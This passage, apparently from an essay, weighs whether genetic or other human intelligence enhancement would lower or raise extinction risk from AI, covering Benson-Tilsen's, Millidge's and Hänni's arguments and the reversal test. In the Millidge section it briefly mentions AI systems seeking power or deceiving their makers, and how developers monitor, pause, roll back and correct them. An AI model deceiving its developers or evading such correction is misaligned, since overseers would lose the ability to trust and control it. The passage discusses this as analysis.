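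Dai also suggests that AI might speed up strategy and philosophy more than science, because those subjects do not have to wait for experiments. But without experiments, bad advice is hard to detect. He recognises that people would need a way to judge how far to trust the answers, and that the public and its leaders might not think to ask the questions or might not believe the answers. Different AI systems might also give different leaders different advice. A government that took such advice would need people able to judge it, and in Dai's fallback those would have to be people alive today.

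## Could smarter people make the danger worse?

The last of the plan's five assumptions is that enhanced people would use their ability to make AI safer. Benson-Tilsen is trying to bring such people into existence, but his *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every way he can think of that enhancement might instead raise the risk from AI. He does not believe all of them, though he writes that some give him real pause.

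### Which research would gain more?

Money and status already draw many able people into capabilities research, despite warnings about AI. Enhanced children would probably hear the same warnings and be offered the same salaries, so many might make the same choice. AI companies could also afford to recruit them aggressively. Benson-Tilsen adds that very smart people tend to like ambitious technical puzzles they can work on alone, such as building AI.

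Besides getting better feedback, capabilities researchers have more ways to make progress than alignment researchers do. They can combine a new training method with many existing designs and data sets, so one idea quickly leads to others, and many groups can work at once. They can also use faster chips, better algorithms and discoveries about the brain, since almost any such advance helps to build *some* kind of mind. Alignment researchers more often make progress by learning why a whole class of solutions won't work. Benson-Tilsen compares this to P versus NP, where mathematicians have ruled out several families of proof, and anyone who doesn't know those results is likely to waste years on a proof from one of those families.

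He concludes that alignment research benefits mostly from extremely smart people, while capabilities research also benefits from moderately smart ones. If so, the risk depends on the kind of enhancement. Raising everyone's IQ by 15 points would multiply the number of people above +3 SD by about 17 but put very few above +7 SD. Giving a million children 50 points each would increase the number above +3 SD by only 6% but put many more above +7 SD. Large IQ gains for a small group would therefore help alignment much more, relative to capabilities research, than small gains for everyone.

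Enhancement could raise the risk even if it sped up AI capabilities and alignment research equally. Suppose an unsafe superintelligence is 20 years away and a safe one 40, and governments need 15 years to agree on a halt. The halt would come in time. If enhanced people doubled the speed of all research but politics moved no faster, the unsafe superintelligence would arrive after 10 years, five years before the halt. Benson-Tilsen thinks politics might well lag like this, because most voters and officials would not be enhanced.

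This is another reason for Yudkowsky and Soares to want the halt first, but enhanced people might also make a halt harder to enforce. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its chips and electricity use. They would have much more trouble finding a few theorists who needed only ordinary computers to look for a new way to build AI. Such blue-sky research depends heavily on difficult ideas, so Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to speed it up more than it speeds up work on large training runs.

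The harm could also begin before any enhanced child grew up. AI companies would have about 20 years' notice that smarter people might replace or stop them, and they might rush to finish their AI work first. A government without an enhancement programme might also rush its AI work if a rival had such a programme.

### Would smarter researchers avoid the danger?

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, replies that good outcomes generally take more understanding than bad ones, so extra brainpower should help safety more than it helps destruction.

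This is hard to reconcile with his point that blue-sky research is especially short of ideas. Whether enhanced people would do more to help alignment or to speed up dangerous AI depends on how close present methods are to dangerous AI. If companies can build a superintelligence just by enlarging today's systems, they need few new ideas, and enhanced people would mainly help alignment. If companies need new ideas, enhanced people might supply those too. Without a halt to AI development, the second case is more likely to leave enhanced children enough time to grow up before dangerous AI arrives, but it is also the case in which they could do the most to bring it closer.

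Benson-Tilsen also argues that smarter capabilities researchers would be more likely to notice the danger in what they were building, and that most leaders of AI companies do not want to die. A person used to exponential growth can look at the first thousand cases of an epidemic and know immediately how soon to worry, and a sufficiently smart researcher might find the danger from a superintelligence just as vivid. Benson-Tilsen accepts that very smart people can deceive themselves, but he thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete, and he gives the example that people rarely jump off roofs because they believe they can fly.

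Yudkowsky's own change of mind about building AI supports this. But Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, disagree about the danger. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun dismisses the idea. People who see the danger also don't always stop. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and all three companies continued to build more powerful systems. A researcher can understand the danger and still want to build such a system first because they expect a competitor to build it anyway.

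Benson-Tilsen also argues that if society steers its ablest people into dangerous research, that is a serious problem with society, and fixing it will take brainpower. He suspects that some critics are insincere, because few of them are working on that problem themselves. But people can be right about a danger without working on it, so this doesn't answer their objection. His main point is fair, but the enhanced people who might fix the problem would grow up at the same time as those who might be steered into dangerous research.

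### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's most general reply is the reversal test, which comes from the Oxford philosophers Bostrom and Ord. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they argue that many people oppose enhancement because they are biased towards whatever already exists. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. About 60% of each group preferred the combination of price and reliability they already had, and only about 6% preferred the other group's.

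The test is for people who think that raising some quantity, such as average intelligence, would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether *lowering* it would do more good than harm. People who also say no to this must believe that the quantity is at a local optimum, where any small change makes things worse. Few possible values can be local optima, so these people need to explain why the present value is one.

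Bostrom and Ord's "double reversal test" is meant to answer objections about the disruption and risk of changing anything. They imagine a poison in the water supply that slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for it. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become smarter than before unless somebody acts. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. The outcome is the same as if people had enhanced their intelligence without any poison, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that such an enhancement would have been good too.

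They are judging all the consequences together, including cures and prosperity. Benson-Tilsen applies the test only to the risk from AI, where it is much weaker. Someone who thought the poison was slowing AI research might regret its removal if they considered only that risk. Anyone who accepts Wei Dai's curve, in which the risk rises with intelligence before it falls, can pass the test by answering that lower intelligence would reduce this risk. Bostrom and Ord allow such answers. They note that the philosopher Michael Sandel, who dislikes parents choosing their children's traits, may pass because he seems to want parents to have less control than they have now.

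In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord also concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. The test might therefore support a gain of five IQ points but not one of 50. Clarke (2016), another philosopher, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they missed one way of meeting its challenge.

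### Is society adapted to present levels?

Bostrom and Ord give height as an example of a trait whose present level may well be best. If everyone became four inches taller, nobody would gain much, and people would need new clothes, cars and buildings. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a similar argument could apply to intelligence. Whatever ability society has to control dangerous technology developed among people of present intelligence. Parents and teachers have long experience of passing on values to ordinary children, and inspectors and courts are used to lies told by ordinary people. Enhanced people might be harder to understand, persuade or catch. Countries might also quarrel so badly over enhancement that they could not cooperate on AI.

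Bostrom and Ord reply that society has to adapt only once, while the benefits are permanent. Their argument is convincing for school timetables and tax codes, but a society that doesn't survive the adjustment never gets the benefits. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% without enhancement, while with enhancement it rises to 3% for 20 years as society adjusts, then falls to 0.2%.

| Years from now | Chance of survival without enhancement | Chance of survival with enhancement |
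|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 54% |
| 50 | 61% | 51% |
| 100 | 37% | 46% |
| 200 | 13% | 38% |

With these invented figures, enhancement greatly improves humanity's long-term chances but makes the next 70 years more dangerous. The adaptation argument is therefore a good reason to keep the adjustment as gradual as possible, but it does not show that enhancement is a mistake.

There is some evidence that society can adapt to higher IQ scores. In many rich countries, average scores rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, and schools and courts coped. But psychologists disagree about how much of this rise was a real gain in ability, and the rise was spread over whole populations and several generations. It is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a small group suddenly became far more able than everyone else.

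Society also doesn't seem well adapted to AI now, since companies are racing to build something their own leaders call dangerous. The present level of human intelligence therefore probably isn't the best one, though this doesn't show whether a higher level would be safer.

The essay *human intelligence may be alignment-limited* raises another reason why the present level of human intelligence could be an optimum. Smarter minds may drift further from the goals that evolution gave them, until the drift outweighs the benefit. The essay also considers a different explanation for why humans are not smarter, which is that high intelligence may require a genome with unusually few harmful mutations. If mutations are the limit, removing them might be a fairly safe way to make people smarter. If drift is the limit, enhanced people might have unfamiliar values, though that would not necessarily be bad.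 Someone who would rather study mathematics than have six children has drifted from evolution's goals, but most people would not call this a moral failing.

### Millidge's case that AI would be easier to align

Beren Millidge, whose 2025 essay interprets the plan as creating a successor species, thinks enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. Researchers fear that an AI might want power or deceive its makers, but we already know that many humans want power and status and that some scheme for years to get them. Power also tends to corrupt people who started out decent. If society came to depend on millions of enhanced people, it would have to trust them, with much weaker ways to check and correct them than developers have for AI.

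| What someone might want to do | With an AI | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor its thoughts | Developers can record its reasoning and examine the network without its noticing | Brain scans reveal little, and the person knows about them |
| Control what it learns | Developers choose the training data | Parents and schools control only part of a child's experience |
| Undo a mistake | Developers can pause it or return to a saved version | Nobody can restore an earlier state of a brain |
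| Correct a fault | Developers can change the network directly | Others can only teach, persuade, reward or punish |
| Repeat a success | Developers can make exact copies | Even clones would differ |
| Learn from an experiment | It often takes days or months | It takes about 20 years |

Genetic engineers who wanted to produce good people would also have to know how genes affect character. Millidge thinks this is at least as hard as predicting what values a network will learn. And if a group of enhanced people turned out to be dangerous, nobody could delete or retrain them. He sees one advantage in that enhanced people would arrive late, and the birth of the first ones would give the world 10 to 20 years of warning.

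A person's values are harder to change than an AI's, but they may need less changing. MIRI fears that training can make an AI behave well without making it care about people, whereas most humans do care about others to some extent, however inconsistently. The tools for changing an AI's values are also less useful than they look if developers cannot tell which systems need correcting, and nobody can yet reliably read a system's motives from its internal workings.

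Millidge replies that humans have no special access to human values. He thinks people learn morality mainly through culture and language, and that language models have learned a great deal of it in the same way. This is a good answer to the claim that only a biological mind could have human values. But if he is right about culture, enhanced children would also learn morality in families and schools, as other children do.

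He also sees the variety among people as a disadvantage, because developers have to align only one AI before copying it, while each enhanced person could go wrong separately. Suppose each enhanced person has a 1% chance of being a dangerous psychopath. A group of 1,000 would probably include about ten, with about 990 others to restrain them. If one AI model had the same 1% chance of being dangerous, there would be a 99% chance that none of its 1,000 copies were dangerous and a 1% chance that all of them were.

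The mixed group is safer if ten dangerous people can do little against the other 990. But if one person acting alone could cause a catastrophe, the mixed group is much worse, because it almost certainly contains somebody dangerous. Enhancement might itself increase the damage one person could do.

### Hänni's answer

Kaarel Hänni, an alignment researcher who posts as "kh", answered Millidge in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* (2026). Hänni's central argument has three steps.

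1. A being's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is made, so a small change in the being makes only a small change in its values.
2. People who grow up in today's societies have pretty good values.
3. Somewhat modified people who grow up in somewhat modified societies would therefore also have pretty good values.

A smarter-than-human AI would be made very differently from a person and develop in a very different setting, so the same reasoning is not reassuring about AI.

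The first step is plausible for small changes. The one-in-10,000 children in the American studies, for example, mostly went into ordinary professions. But values could change smoothly as intelligence rises and still change fast, and nobody knows how fast they would change at +7 SD. Similar values don't always prevent harm, either. Two people who want the same house are in conflict because their values are so similar. Much of what Millidge fears comes from motives that nearly everyone shares.

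Hänni also expects change to be slow enough for people to correct it. Each step in human enhancement would take years, so voters, researchers and governments could think about it before the next one. They would also start with a much better idea of what a million human Einsteins would be like than of what a million AIs would be like. Skull size and the existing stock of useful gene variants would limit progress, at least at first. Several other things would protect ordinary people:

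- Enhanced people would still be expensive to create and support, so ordinary people's work would probably keep its value for a long time.
- They would need the same air, food and climate as everyone else.
- They would grow up in many families and countries, while one company might control the most powerful AI.
- Laws that stopped someone from cheating a young genius's parents out of their property would protect other people as well.

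These are good reasons to expect a gentler transition than one driven by AI, but they don't guarantee a good outcome for people who are not enhanced. Hänni considers an extreme case in which enhanced people form their own state and kill everyone else. Hänni calls this very bad but thinks it is pretty important that it would "still be a human future". That may be little comfort to readers who mainly want themselves and their families to survive.

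Hänni also has a different goal from Yudkowsky and Soares. *An Advent of Thought* (2025), a series of notes by Hänni, proposes that humanity keep growing more intelligent indefinitely and never create a separate mind that outgrows it. Human values would then have to survive one enhancement after another, perhaps for centuries. Yudkowsky and Soares would need only one group of enhanced people to be trustworthy, but that group would have to design a superintelligence.

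### Modest and gradual enhancement

Yudkowsky and Soares think that enhancing people much less than Millidge imagines would avoid most of what worries him. On If Anyone Builds It, they write that the researchers would only need to become able enough to design an aligned superintelligence, and would not have to stay sane while growing into vast superintelligences themselves. That would leave the familiar problem of getting a group of people to work for a common purpose. They expect this to be manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, become smarter only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

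These conditions are much easier to meet with enhanced adults than with enhanced embryos. A programme could choose adults with a long record of honesty, enhance them a little, and check how they had changed before going further. The adults could also watch for changes in themselves. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a forum essay, argues that people can steer changes in their own values better than companies can steer an AI's, because people can observe their own minds. That may be optimistic, given how poorly people see their own biases, but an adult at least remembers having different values. A child enhanced from conception has no earlier self to compare with, and nobody can tell whether an embryo is altruistic. However, the only methods with a fairly clear route to a large gain in intelligence are genetic.

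Enhancing embryos cautiously would also take decades. If a programme raised IQs by 15 points at a time and waited for each group to turn 20 before starting the next, the fourth group would be the first to gain more than 50 points, and its members would turn 20 about 80 years after the first births. A halt with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have only a one in five chance of lasting that long. If clinics instead introduced a stronger method every three years, they would produce six more groups before the first one grew up. Enhancement would still be slow compared with AI development, but too fast for anyone to see how one group turned out as adults before the next was born.

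### A chosen team or open access?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe their researchers as a "crack team" of genetically engineered geniuses. Benson-Tilsen instead assumes that enhancement would be open to anyone who wanted it. He thinks inventors have a strong, though not absolute, moral duty to share their methods immediately, and he expects that restricting access would cause a lot of justified conflict. Parents already use embryo screening to avoid disease, so in his view society has a strong claim to equal access once the expensive early stage is over. He also prefers to defend open access because it is the harder case, and the argument for enhancement is stronger if it lowers the risk from AI even when nobody chooses who gets it.

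A closed programme could at least try to keep enhancement away from people who would misuse it. With open access, capabilities research would get its usual share of able people, and there might also be many small gains, the kind that help capabilities research most. But a closed programme would need somebody to decide who was good enough, and that person could abuse the power.

A partial solution would be to let anyone have enhanced children but to choose carefully who works on superintelligence. An institute could hire enhanced adults who had shown good character, as it would hire anyone else, and would not have to judge embryos. But it would have no control over the enhanced people it turned away. Some of them might go to an AI company, and only a halt to AI development could address that risk.

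Parents might also try to select embryos for kindness. In the discussion of Hänni's essay, one participant thought that people could edit personality and even ethics if they made the effort. Another was wary, because personality is harder to define and measure than IQ, and parents might not understand what it is like to have an extremely disagreeable child. Some parents or governments might want obedient children, and obedience would be a particularly bad trait in a brilliant researcher whose government wanted to win an AI race.

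In practice, access would depend on the price. The same wary participant, who has published an analysis on the Berkeley Genomics Project's website, guesses that a strongly enhanced embryo could eventually cost $5,000 to $25,000, close to the present price of IVF. The participant does not expect society to split into two castes, because parents would want different things and scientists can so far use only about 20% of the influences on IQ. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of castes, but the children of rich parents could still be much more able on average, since rich parents would probably adopt each new method first.

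The participant wants governments to subsidise enhancement with vouchers that parents could spend as they chose. They think a government that subsidised only the traits it approved of would be moving towards eugenics. Critics already see eugenics in the ideas of Yudkowsky's circle, as in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. A programme that recruited a few hundred exceptionally able couples would need far fewer births than one open to everybody, but it would be much harder to defend against the charge of eugenics.

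### Power without wisdom

Benson-Tilsen compares raising intelligence alone to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. The comparison is probably too harsh, because more intelligent people are better at many kinds of reasoning, though not at recognising their own side's mistakes. Enhanced people would therefore gain some self-control, but perhaps not the kind that alignment needs most. One reader of his essay wanted a test of wisdom, so that programmes could aim to raise wisdom as well as IQ. Nobody has such a test, so for now the people running a programme would increase what they could measure and hope that wisdom followed.

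Good judgement would matter especially in the first generation of enhanced people. Benson-Tilsen worries that they would get to know one another, come to share the same views and stop noticing one another's errors. Both they and other people might trust their judgement too much. If they wrongly decided that they could build a superintelligence safely, they might be very good at persuading governments to let them try.

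A team that solved alignment would have a large say in the first superintelligence's goals, and so more power than any group has ever had. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people could reasonably fear a power grab. They think a good institution could prevent one, but its supervisors would be less able than the people they supervised, which is also a central problem with AI. Enhanced people would be easier to supervise than AI in some ways, because they can't copy themselves overnight and the police can arrest them. Governments could set up rival teams in different countries and require each to convince the others, and ordinary experts, before anyone built anything. This would give much less protection if the teams had all studied with the same teachers.

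### Children made for a task

No child can agree to be enhanced. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas and others object that genetic engineering gives the living unjustified power over people who are not yet born. Bostrom and Ord answer that parents already influence their children a great deal through choice of partner, the mother's diet in pregnancy and upbringing. They ask anyone who opposes more influence whether less would be better. They accept that this test can't settle every moral objection of this kind.

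Their answer works fairly well for parents who want a healthy, clever child and will let the child decide how to use those gifts, but less well for a programme that creates children to solve alignment. Such children might grow up believing that billions of lives depend on their choice of career. Benson-Tilsen worries that the parents most eager to use enhancement may also be most inclined to enlist their children in a cause.

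The plan creates a temptation to pressure the children into alignment work, because it needs far fewer births if more of them choose it. Some forms of influence seem harmless, such as good teachers, interesting problems and an honest account of why the work matters. Stronger pressure could easily backfire. A child who resented having been made for a purpose would have an unusually strong reason to rebel against it, perhaps by building AI.
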